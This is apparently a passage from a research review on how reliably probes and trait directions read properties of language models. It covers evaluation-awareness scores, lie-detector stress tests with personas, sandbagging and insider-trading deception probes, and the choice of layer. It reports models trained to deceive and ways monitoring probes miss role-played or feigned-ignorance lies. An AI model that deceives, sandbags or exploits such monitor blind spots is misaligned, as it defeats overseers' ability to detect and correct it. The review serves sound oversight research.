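The same problem arises with human raters. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* analyses ratings of 299 medical students, each assessed twice by three raters. Differences between students accounted for 23% of the variance, differences between raters for 59% and differences between occasions for 18%. Adding raters made the average much more reliable, while asking the same rater again added little because it mostly repeated that rater's opinion.

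Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, turns this observation into a method for planning measurements. The researcher first names the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores should tell apart. In the medical example it is the student, and in Noël's study it is the model. The researcher then lists the facets, the conditions that could just as well have been different. Noël's are the pair of framings and the block of items used. Each score is then a sum of parts:

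score = overall average + model + framing + item + model × framing + model × item + remainder

The framing part alone doesn't change a ranking, since a framing that adds 0.05 to every model's score keeps the models in the same order. The model × framing part changes the order because it measures how much more a framing raises some models' scores than others'. In the table above, the smallest model ranks first when the contrast is a private chat and last when it is an agent's job.

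The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in the averaged scores that reflects lasting differences between models and not this kind of reordering. For k pairs of framings and n blocks of items, it is

G = Vm / (Vm + Vmf/k + Vmi/n + Vr/(kn))

where Vm is the variance between models, Vmf the variance of the model × framing part, Vmi that of the model × item part and Vr that of the remainder. A coefficient of 1 would mean that any framings and items give the same ranking, and researchers conventionally aim for 0.80. In the Qwen2.5 models, Noël found that the model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. The coefficient for the usual design, with one pair of framings and one sample of items, was 0.018.

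A short calculation shows where the trouble lies. Set Vm to 1. Then Vmf is about 46 and Vmi about 3.4, which are values that reproduce Noël's published limits. Leaving out Vr keeps the sums short, though it makes every result look slightly better. With one pair of framings and the study's four blocks of items,

G = 1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4/4) = 1/47.85 = 0.021

With ten times as many items, the last term shrinks from 0.85 to 0.085 and nothing else changes:

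G = 1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4/40) = 1/47.09 = 0.021

With ten times as many pairs of framings instead,

G = 1 / (1 + 46/10 + 3.4/4) = 1/6.45 = 0.16

Adding items does not help because it only reduces an already small term. As the number of framings grows without limit, G approaches 1/1.85, or 0.54. At that point the items are the main source of error, so adding more becomes worthwhile. With 100 pairs of framings and 40 blocks of items, G would be about 0.65.

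Noël estimates that nine pairs would reach a coefficient of 0.80 if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest. With the differences measured among the Qwen2.5 models, however, no number of pairs would reach 0.80 with four blocks of items. Recombining a few prompts to make more pairs also helps less than it appears to. The 36 pairs came from only twelve framings. The coefficient for the whole study was 0.629 when the analysis treated the pairs as 36 separate choices, but 0.257 when it accounted for the shared framings.

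A coefficient can be low because the instrument is poor or because the objects it measures differ little. Bathroom scales accurate to a kilogram will always rank a child and an adult correctly, but may misrank four adults of nearly the same weight. Noël's results for the other families show how much the differences between objects matter.

| Family | Sizes | Range of correlations | Positive | Model's share of variance | Coefficient | Model × framing relative to model × item |
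|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 | 13.4 times |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 | 7.7 times |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 | 2.1 times |

The coefficient for Qwen2.5 is 0.012 here because Noël recalculated it to make the families comparable. In all three families, the model × framing part was larger than the part due to the model, and no coefficient came near 0.80. But the model's share was about 16 times as large in OLMo-2 as in Qwen2.5, so the figure of 0.8% describes four particular models rather than probes in general.

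The problem also affects tests of behaviour. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the same theory to tests of how safely models behave, using five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model). The largest source of variance was that different benchmarks favoured different models. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879, nearly the whole possible range. Noël gives no such interval for the Qwen2.5 components, which rest on four models, so they are probably also very uncertain.

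### Choices that papers leave unstated

Two researchers who follow the same published description may calculate different scores even from the same prompts. Noël wrote 12 versions of the calculation, all consistent with the published accounts. They differed, for example, in which layers counted towards the maximum, whether blank tokens entered the average, whether long prompts were cut short and which characters marked the end of a line. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. The coefficient was 0.526 with the version held fixed and 0.041 when the result also had to hold across versions.

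Some of these choices seem too trivial to mention in a paper. At one point in the project, saving a file changed its line endings, which changed how the model divided the text into tokens and reversed the sign of a main result. Chaudhary and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, the markup that separates speakers' messages. The default template gave a substantially higher score than the other two. Noël also found that two of the published score files stored layers and items in the opposite order to the rest. The sign of the published relationship with size depends on which order the researchers intended, and Noël takes no position on that.

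This source of error is easier to remove than the choice of prompts, because researchers can publish their code and apply one version to every model. They would still need to show that the version they chose was not unusual. In a separate comparison of nine versions, the coefficient within a single version ranged from 0.048 to 0.477.

### The content-free direction

A score needs a baseline, and 0 is the wrong one here. A content-free direction, built by the same procedure with scrambled labels, shows what score arises without the property of interest. For contrast pairs with activations a and b, the real direction is the average of a − b over all n pairs. The content-free version gives each pair a random sign:

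d = (1/n) · Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

Everything else stays the same, including the prompts, the averaging over tokens and the choice of the best layer.

Such a direction scores above 0 for two reasons. First, the score is the best result from dozens of layers, and one of them will usually do well by luck. Second, the two groups of test prompts differ in many ways. The prompts labelled as testing are multiple-choice questions, while the others are real user requests, and word counts alone separate the two groups almost perfectly. Almost any direction in activation space will pick up some of this difference.

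Noël built content-free directions from Manek's contrast pairs and compared their scores with Manek's published scores for four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's code contained two ways of formatting the prompts, with no record of which produced the published scores, so Noël tried both. Across the eight combinations of model and format, the content-free direction scored 70% to 116% of the published score. It exceeded the published score twice, both times for the 7B model, where it averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other, against a published 0.190. The published score beat the content-free baseline by two standard deviations for one model in the first format and for two other models in the second.

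The result shows that a high score on this test set is weak evidence that a model represents being tested. Noël does not conclude from it that the models lack such a representation.

The baseline can also be too strict. If every contrast pair gave exactly the same difference between a and b, random signs would produce a multiple of the real direction. Since the score ignores length and sign, the "content-free" direction would then score as well as the real one. Manek's pairs vary enough that this should have little effect. It could matter more for a trait direction built from a few instructions and the same 20 questions, so an auditor should check how closely the scrambled directions resemble the real one.

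Noël ran a similar comparison for refusal, which is closer to character than test recognition. Only three of the 11 combinations of model and concept, which covered both refusal and test recognition, beat their baseline by two standard deviations. For refusal, however, the real directions separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, so they had little room to exceed the baseline.

### Replies to the criticism

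Chaudhary and colleagues found that scores rise with model size, and this result survived the correction Noël could apply. Picking the best layer involves some luck, which could favour larger models because they tend to have more layers. When Noël subtracted this effect from the scores, the correlation between score and model size fell only from +0.600 to +0.561. A comparison with content-free directions would be a harder test, but it would require running all 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Manek's claim that the best layer moves earlier in larger models held up less well, because the best layer was too unstable to locate.

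Noël attributes the conflict between the two studies to the choice of framings, since a single design can produce both signs. This explanation is doubtful because both studies appear to have used the same 203 contrast pairs, created by Nguyen and colleagues. If so, the wording of the pairs cannot explain the disagreement. The two studies tested different generations of models, and they may have formatted the prompts or processed the activations differently.

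Chaudhary and colleagues' exclusion of Qwen models from their main analysis may also have mattered. They left these models out because the scores followed an unusual pattern, which they linked to reports that the models had been trained on benchmark material. In Noël's data, small Qwen2.5 models outscored large ones under half of the 36 pairs. The unusual pattern might therefore have come from the prompts, and testing only one set of prompts cannot rule this out.

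Critics of Noël's design can object that 36 deliberately varied pairs exaggerate the problem. Noël replies that both published correlations fall within the range the pairs produced. That is a weak defence, because a range from −0.988 to +0.939 contains almost every possible correlation. A sample of prompts written independently by different researchers would settle the matter.

A related objection is that the framings do not all mean the same thing. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on applying generalizability theory to language models' ratings, warns that a rewording that changes what is measured is a new instrument, not another version of the old one. A model might respond differently to supervisors looking for misconduct than to a leaderboard that ranks ability, and a good probe would detect the difference. On this view, some of the model × framing variance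 is real information about the models. But the objection also counts against studies with a single framing, because they report their score as "evaluation awareness" in general, not as awareness of one kind of test.

### Do character traits behave the same way?

The closest evidence on a character trait comes from Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They used nine methods to build directions for risk-taking, then steered four open models with them. Some directions came from descriptions of personality, including one built with the persona-vectors method. Others came from the model's own choices in games that offer larger rewards for greater risk, such as pumping up a balloon that may burst.

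Directions from descriptions changed the models' answers to personality and risk questionnaires in 31 of 40 tests, judged against the effect of random directions, but changed behaviour in the games in none of 40. Directions from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on the questionnaires. Directions from explicit instructions to take or avoid risks in the game affected both. However, when the researchers removed simple cues such as a preference for larger numbers, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

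How closely two directions aligned depended mostly on which kinds of method had produced them, which explained 60% of the variation. The layer explained 4.5% and the model 0.6%. This supports the critics, because "the direction for risk-taking" depended heavily on how the researchers built it. It does not replicate Noël's result, since the nine methods differed in much more than wording and the tests involved steering, not reading. Still, it gives auditors reason to worry that a direction built from descriptions of a trait reflects how a model talks about the trait more than how it acts.

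In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) found more stable directions. They built directions for 385 traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by asking it to play fictional characters, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for cunning. Directions built from different pairs of characters had a median correlation of 0.595 when they represented the same trait and 0.003 when they represented different traits. Changing the characters therefore changed a trait's direction, but much of it stayed the same.

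They also compared three kinds of prompt on 220 traits. For each kind, they measured how well the relations among the directions matched the relations among traits in millions of human ratings. The correlation was 0.635 when the prompt named only the trait, 0.707 when it named only a character and 0.775 when it named both. The match varied with the wording but was substantial for all three kinds of prompt.

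This is good evidence that trait directions are not merely products of their prompts. The test is milder than Noël's in one respect, because the different characters acted in the same scenarios and usually under the same trait word. It also used only one model, so it cannot show whether models would rank in the same order when the prompts change, which is where Noël found the most serious problem.

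The usual method for building trait directions already provides some protection because it pools about five pairs of instructions, while each of Noël's directions uses only one. The protection may be small if one model writes all five pairs in one session, because they are likely to be more alike than pairs from five independent authors.

Researchers could test this with a trait such as sycophancy by having independent writers produce several instructions that elicit it and several that suppress it. In each of a few dozen models, they would build a direction from every pairing of an eliciting and a suppressing instruction, then use each direction to score the model on ordinary questions that never mention the trait. If supporters are right, the models should rank in roughly the same order whichever instructions are used. If the model × prompt interaction accounts for more of the variation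 in scores than the model itself does, Noël's criticism applies to character as well.

Trait directions usually come from the model's answers, so a new instruction changes the text as well as the framing. Noël's design avoided this problem. To separate the two effects, the experiment would need a second version in which every model reads the same fixed answers.

The experiment would also need a separate measure of sycophantic behaviour, because a score can be reliable without being valid. Kishore demonstrates this with simulated ratings of messages written by language learners. Averaging over four prompts and three models gave a reliability coefficient of 0.93, but the ratings still rose more with length than human ratings did, because Kishore had built that bias into all the simulated models. Directions for sycophancy could likewise agree with one another because they all track length.

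Finally, the answer may depend on what the auditor wants to compare. Noël's coefficients concern ranking models. An auditor who monitors a single model needs to rank its conversations, so the object of measurement is the conversation, and the variance that matters is conversation × prompt. A direction that ranks models unreliably might still rank one model's conversations well. Researchers could test this in the same experiment by scoring many conversations from each model with every direction.

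## The case that confounds can be designed out

Some researchers accept the critics' evidence but think better examples can fix the problem. In their view, a readout picks up a confound because the trait and the confound always appeared together in the examples used to build it. Adding examples that contain one without the other should then correct the readout.

Contrast prompts show how this would work, because every sycophantic response follows an instruction to be sycophantic. Suppose that showing the trait adds t to the average activation, and that the sycophantic instruction adds c, whatever the response says. The usual subtraction gives

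v = (t + c) − 0 = t + c

Now suppose that the researcher also places candid responses under the sycophantic instruction and sycophantic responses under the candid one. Half the responses on each side then follow the sycophantic instruction, so

v = (t + c/2) − c/2 = t

and the effect of the instruction cancels. This works only if the researcher knows about c, and if t is the same under both instructions.

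Most of the evidence for this view comes from probes for truth and lying, not probes for character traits. Facts are convenient because researchers can vary the instructions, the speaker and the wording while the right answer stays the same.

### Two labels that always agree

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolated the problem in a simple game. The system prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted to those conversations could be following either. With rivals they are always opposites, so any probe's scores there obey

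AUROC for the true value + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Gemma-2-9B learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time. A probe for the true value, fitted only on allies, scored an average of 0.006 on rivals over three training runs. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value could still be read from them, although the first score alone might have suggested that the model had hidden or lost it.

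The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. Too few examples would more likely produce a score near 0.5 than one near 0, so separating the two labels probably explains most of the difference between the scores. However, the prompt states the secret value, so the probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief.

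When two labels always agree, the data do not determine which one a probe will follow. Two other models ended up giving every rival the same answer regardless of the secret, and in both, probes fitted on conversations with allies ranked the true value well (0.815 and 0.969). In another experiment, Jayabahu applied two probes to the same model under the same instructions. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, but with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

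### The stress test of lie detectors

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for similar faults in published probes. They had three open models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, play 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five personas are from the real world, such as a flat-earther, five from fiction, such as a Party member from *1984*, and five from history, such as a medieval physician. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. An AI judge and then one of the researchers checked that the assistant had the facts right and that the persona clearly contradicted them.

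The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even if the persona would believe it. This differs from ordinary usage, in which an actor playing a flat-earther is not lying. The researchers chose this definition for safety reasons, because the user reads the same falsehood either way.

They tested eight earlier probes and their own version of one of these, adapted to chat. The probes differ mainly in their training data. Most scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama when the responses were left as the models wrote them. But a probe could score well on these responses without detecting lies, because every true response followed the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one followed a persona prompt.

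The shared-persona test removes this clue. The researchers took the true answer the model gave as an assistant and placed it after the persona prompt, as if the model had said it in character. The same flat-earther prompt comes before both the claim that the Earth is round and the claim that it is flat, so a probe has to tell the two answers apart.

To find out what the probes were detecting, von Klinski and colleagues also built three test sets in which truth conflicts with a property that usually accompanies it. One such property is likelihood, since models trained to be honest tend to give true answers a higher probability. In the original data, the true answer was more likely in 83% of pairs. The likelihood test reverses this with a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer. After 16 rounds of mostly wrong answers, the model is more likely to answer the next question wrongly.

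The persona-belief test has the model play someone who holds a false belief, but the prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with that belief. For example, Nora privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. In the compliance test, the correct answer breaks an instruction and the wrong answer follows it. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requires a number in square brackets, and the answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

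The table gives the AUROC of the new probe and five others on Llama, with true answers as the positive cases.

| Training data | As written | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe: facts, with some instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
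| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Facts under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |

The last two probes fell from about 0.9 to below chance under the shared persona, usually giving the persona's falsehood a higher truthfulness score than the fact. The model would not have given the true answer in that context, but unfamiliar text alone does not explain the drop. When Von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false answer is the one out of place, the two probes scored 0.819 and 0.991.

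The probes whose performance held steady support the case for better data. One was trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same system prompt and user, and the other on true and false statements that followed the same request. The prompt could not predict the label in either case. The two probes that fell below chance were trained on data in which an instruction to be honest or dishonest revealed the label.

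Compliance caused the most widespread failure. On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on that test. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked lies above truths on the original responses (0.196). Reversing it to correct that error would have made it fail the compliance test too.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a separate study of deception probes, describes the same fault in a more realistic setting. A model in a role that set loyalty against truthfulness was asked what Boeing knew about its software problems before two crashes. It answered truthfully, but a general deception probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe may have classified telling the truth as deceptive when the role called for a lie. It also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

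However, the compliance test poorly predicts which probes fail under the shared persona. The probe trained on replies in the same context had the lowest compliance score in the table, 0.032, but scored 0.901 under the shared persona, where the true answer also goes against the prompt. Choosing the right brackets may be too narrow a form of compliance to represent staying in character.

### Why the new probe works

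The researchers trained the new probe on simple facts about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the symbols of chemical elements. In two-thirds of the training data, the user asks for a fact and the researchers fill in a true or false statement as the reply. Half of these statements contain a negation. In the remaining third, the researchers use the system prompt to instruct the model to give the wrong answer. For example, they tell it to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers fill in both answers, labeling "Yes" true and "No" false.

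In these conflicting examples, the true answer disobeys the instruction and is also the less likely one. The models gave the obedient wrong answer more than 99% of the probability they assigned to the two answers. A probe that treated obedience as truth would get every one of these examples wrong, and one that treated disobedience as truth would fail on the plain statements, where a falsehood is, if anything, the answer that disobeys the request for a fact. Among the properties the researchers considered, only truth fits both kinds of example.

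How much this helps depends on the model. On Llama, an earlier version of the probe, trained on bare statements, scored 0.607 under the shared persona. Reading it at the token that ends the model's turn raised the score to 0.898, so most of the improvement came from a change unrelated to separating confounds. Putting the statements in a chat made little difference (0.885), and adding conflicting examples raised the score to 0.975, even without the chemical symbols. Conflicting examples seem to have mattered far more on Gemma 4, where the chat version without them scored only 0.215, against 0.988 for the new probe.

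The perfect scores on the three confounder tests are weaker evidence. Von Klinski and colleagues say the scores are not very surprising, because they designed the training data to separate truth from the confounds they had identified. The likelihood test even uses one-word yes and no answers, like the conflicting examples. The persona belief test is a partial exception because the training data contain no characters with beliefs of their own, but three of the earlier probes also scored 1.000 on it.

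The shared-persona score of 0.976 is more informative, because the new probe never saw role-play in training. That test is not fully independent either, since truth is opposed to likelihood and compliance there too. The probe was also weaker on fictional personas, scoring 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The researchers suggest that models mix fictional facts with real ones because their training data contains so much about these worlds. On Gemma 3, the probe trained on replies in the same context did slightly better overall under the shared persona, at 0.934 against 0.900.

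### A probe that passed every test and still failed

One result on Gemma 4 limits how much these tests can establish. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on the original responses, likelihood and persona belief, and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 under the shared persona. An auditor who had tested it for all three known confounds would have approved it, even though it gets most role-played lies backwards. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounds to find.

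The way this probe works suggests one candidate. It reads the model's activations as the model answers the follow-up question, while the persona prompt is still in force. A model playing a committed flat-earther that has just said the Earth is round might answer, in character, that it lied. If so, the confound is persona belief after all, in a stronger form than Nora's arithmetic. A test set can rule out only the forms of a confound that its designers included, so this one could have missed the stronger form.

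A probe can also fail these tests and still work. Another earlier probe contrasts yes and no answers to a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?" On Gemma 4, it scored 0.257 on likelihood and 0.001 on persona belief, but 0.916 under the shared persona. On Llama, the same method scored 0.325 under the shared persona. This suggests that its success on Gemma 4 was partly luck, which is a reason to repeat such tests on every model an auditor wants to monitor.

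The personas also came from short system prompts in single-turn conversations. A model that drifts out of its assistant persona over a long conversation may behave differently.

### When the trait and the confound overlap

Balanced data can remove a known confound from the direction, but the confound is still in the activations that the direction reads. Even if v = t exactly, adding the confound to a text changes its score by

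c·t / |t|

This is zero only when c and t are at right angles. If a model represents two properties along similar directions, a readout for one will respond to the other, no matter how carefully the researcher balances the examples.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured both sources of error with probes for sentiment and occupation in two open models. One task was to detect a restaurant review's opinion of the service, with its opinion of the food as the confound. Klein trained probes on reviews in which the two opinions agreed 90% of the time, then tested them on reviews in which people had rewritten only the comments about the food. On Qwen2.5-7B, these edits moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap in score between the two classes of service. All the probes in that range were statistically as accurate as the best one, so accuracy did not reveal the problem.

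When Klein made the two opinions independent in training, most of the effect disappeared. The remaining shift was at most 8% of the gap in the other tasks, which covered product reviews and the biographies of surgeons and nurses, but it was as high as 28% in the restaurant reviews for some of the best Qwen probes. The directions for food and service had a cosine between 0.65 and 0.83, and this overlap roughly predicted how much food affected a plain difference of averages, even with balanced data. Trait directions are usually computed as a difference of averages, so trait readouts may be especially affected.

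Klein also tested a confound that has no natural link to the target. In ordinary product reviews, writers refer to themselves about equally often whether they liked the product or not. When Klein selected training reviews so that self-reference went with negative sentiment, the probes picked up self-reference more strongly than negation, which does go with negative sentiment in ordinary reviews. A trait readout could acquire a confound in the same way from the habits of the model that wrote its examples. A sycophancy readout could therefore track length even if length and sycophancy are unrelated in everyday text.

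If researchers can label the confound, they can also remove its direction from the activations before training the probe. On Qwen, this reduced the effect of changing a person's gender in the surgeon and nurse example from 22% to 7% of the gap, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Like balancing, the method only works on confounds the researcher has named.

### Character traits and changing personas

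*From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) is the closest attempt to apply this approach to character. It studied the Big Five traits in an 8-billion-parameter model. For each trait, Zhang, Wang and Su wrote 500 pairs of reactions, with both reactions in a pair responding to the same situation, one high in the trait and one low. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into narrower features, to look for features that were active much more often on one side than on the other.

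Rewriting the reactions with different vocabulary and grammar tested whether the features depended on particular words. The agreeableness feature was active in 202 agreeable reactions and 45 disagreeable ones before the rewriting, and in 224 and 64 after it. For neuroticism, the gap between the two kinds of reaction narrowed from 274 to 151. Steering with the chosen features also shifted the model's choices in both directions on a separate set of situations.

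This is good evidence that the features respond to more than topic or wording. It does not rule out differences that paraphrasing would preserve, such as agreeable reactions being warmer. The agreeableness feature was also inactive in well over half of the agreeable reactions, so a readout based on it alone would miss many cases.

The pairs keep the situation the same, but they don't test the assumption that a trait has the same direction whatever role the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this by extracting trait directions again while the model played different personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness differed materially between personas, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how steering changed behaviour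 and how well probes worked. A readout built on the default assistant may therefore get worse as the model moves away from that persona, which is when monitoring matters most.

Balanced data can reduce this problem but not remove it. Suppose a trait's directions under two personas are equally long and 60 degrees apart. A readout built on the first persona would respond to the trait in the second at cos 60°, or half strength. A readout built on both would lie midway between the two directions and respond to each at cos 30°, or 87% of full strength. The trait's direction under a persona left out of the data could still lie much further from the readout.

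Research on preferences suggests that some of what a readout measures carries over between personas. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B would choose as its default assistant, then applied it to the model in other personas. One was an evil persona whose preferences had a weak negative correlation with the assistant's (r = −0.146). The probe's scores still correlated with the evil persona's choices at +0.243, whereas a probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have predicted them worse than chance. This shows that the personas share part of their representation of preference, but the correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. The researchers also found that each probe was biased towards the persona it was trained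 on.

These two lines of work require opposite behavior from a readout. Under von Klinski and colleagues' definition of lying, a lie detector should ignore the persona and report what the default assistant believes, whereas a preference probe should follow the persona, because the persona is making the choice. An auditor of character usually wants a readout that follows the persona. If a model takes on the role of a flatterer, the sycophancy score should rise because of what the model says, and not merely because the prompt describes a flatterer.

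A version of the shared-persona test could check whether a sycophancy readout measures the reply or the instruction in the prompt. The auditor would place a candid reply and a sycophantic one after a prompt to act as a flatterer, then place the same two replies after a prompt to act as a blunt adviser. A sound readout should score the sycophantic reply higher after both prompts. If changing the prompt moves the score more than changing the reply does, the readout is mostly measuring the instruction.

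### Choosing the components that transfer

Balancing requires researchers to name each confound. Another approach is to look for the parts of an activation that keep working in new settings, in the hope of removing confounds nobody has thought of.

This assumes that all the settings share some part of the signal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) presents evidence for a general truth direction alongside directions specific to one domain. It also reports that training a model to be an assistant moves sycophantic lies further from other kinds of falsehood. A detector that transfers well between factual topics could therefore still miss a model that lies to please its user.

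In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) searched directly for the transferable part. They trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-play and tested them on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. They first found the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions along which those activations varied most. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved a role-play probe's score on the new dataset, and stopped when no addition helped.

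The search selected 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the dataset. It raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on one of the insider-trading sets, in which the model reports on its own trading, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. Both improved scores were close to those of probes trained on the new datasets. The components that the original probe had relied on most did not transfer well, which suggests that the probe had learned features specific to the role-play.

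However, the search needs labelled examples from the new setting to choose the components, and an auditor who had such labels could train a probe there instead. The result shows that a transferable signal exists, but not how to find it in a setting where nobody yet knows which responses are deceptive.

Yoo and Skapars therefore tried a way of selecting components that needs no such labels. A language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast between them and rated how well it should generalise. The 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best selection on the insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. These results come from one model and one training dataset.

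The persona directions of Mahadik and Skapars, which improved transfer in small models, also need no labels from the new setting. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the deception direction for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on a harder kind of lie. In these lies, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it does know. At one commonly used layer, the direction usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than these lies (AUROC 0.148). The original deceptive personas all deceived by controlling what they disclosed, and none denied knowing something.

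Al Zami and colleagues added personas that feign ignorance, along with honest counterparts, but this improved the score for the wrong reason. A direction built from the new personas alone flagged nearly every reply that said "I do not know", whether true or false. The researchers then compared lies with honest denials in the same words. On Llama and Qwen, none of their three main persona directions did better than random directions could.

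The researchers next tried to remove differences in the wording of the replies. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and placed the same denial after each, so that it was a lie after the first set and honest after the second. The direction between the two sets separated the lies from the honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. But although the replies now matched, the questions differed, and a classifier given only the text identified which set a question came from 95% of the time. A direction built from more closely matched questions met all 11 criteria that the researchers had fixed in advance, but the text classifier still succeeded on those questions 86% of the time.

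## Which layer and which token the score is read from

Reading a score requires choosing a layer and a rule for selecting tokens. A model computes different things at different layers and token positions, so changing either choice can change what the score measures, even when the contrast prompts and the text stay the same. Papers usually list both choices among the technical details, even though sensible alternatives can give noticeably different scores.

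### From single words to context

The most detailed evidence on layers concerns emotions, not character traits. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of prompts that differed in one place and compared the emotion scores layer by layer. In one pair, a user married for ten years says things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately, then writes about an anniversary party in identical words. At the word "hard" or "good", the "happy" score differed most in the early layers. Over the shared words about the party, the score barely differed in the early layers but still differed substantially in the late ones.

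The Tylenol prompts gave a similar result. In early layers, the "terrified" score at the digit that sets the dose did not differ systematically between 1,000 and 8,000 mg, since neither number is frightening by itself. It did differ in later layers, which combine the number with the drug and the user's request.

Scores read from early layers also failed to reflect negation. When a user mentioned an emotion, its score rose at that word whether the user was "feeling" or "not feeling" it. By the late layers, the score for the negated version had dropped to nearly zero. An auditor who read sycophancy from an early layer might therefore score "I won't flatter you" as flattery. The emotion study didn't test traits, but the same problem probably arises with them, because an early layer has had little chance to combine a word with its context.

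Late layers have a different drawback. They carry context forward, so the score for a sentence depends on what came before it. This is useful for measuring character, which should show across sentences, but it means the score can also reflect the subject of the conversation and any instructions in the prompt.

Sofroniew and colleagues also checked whether the emotions keep the same arrangement from layer to layer. They calculated the cosine between every pair of emotion directions at 14 evenly spaced layers, and the resulting tables were similar from the early-middle layers to the late ones. Fear, for example, stays close to anxiety and far from joy across that range. A given text could still get different scores at different layers, so the choice of layer may matter even within the range. For most of their analyses, the researchers used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model,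 where they had evidence that the directions represent the emotion that shapes the next words.

### Where trait directions settle

For character traits, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found a more abrupt change. They built directions for six traits, including sycophancy, evil and humour, at every layer of two open models. Each direction turned gradually through the early layers, then sharply at the attention part of one layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens. It stayed almost constant after that. The sharp turn came at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B.

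The residual stream is a running total, so a sharp turn means that this attention layer added something large and new. A readout from an earlier layer might still predict the trait, but only from other information, such as the wording of an instruction.

Three attention heads in that layer contributed most to the direction for every trait. When Izawa and colleagues switched off the high-contributing heads there and in two other layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the model showed the prompted traits much less, but its answers stayed coherent and it kept its general knowledge. They call these heads "style modulation heads" because they mainly change the manner of the text. If the same few heads produce both character and style, the two are hard to separate, and a trait direction taken after the turn may contain a good deal of tone. The researchers did not test this, since their aim was to steer the models.

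The pattern also varies between models and traits. Steering results indicated layer 19 for hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, while in Gemma-3-12B the directions changed sharply several times across layers. An auditor therefore cannot assume that each model has a single layer after which readouts are reliable.

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) compared activations for statements that did or did not fit each of 14 personas, including the Big Five traits. They used three open models and took the activation at each statement's last token. The two groups generally separated best in the final third of the layers. For agreeableness in Llama 3 8B, the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when groups are compact and far apart, rose from 0.50 at layer 1 to 0.79 at layer 31, the last. For some personas and measures, separation was better in earlier layers.

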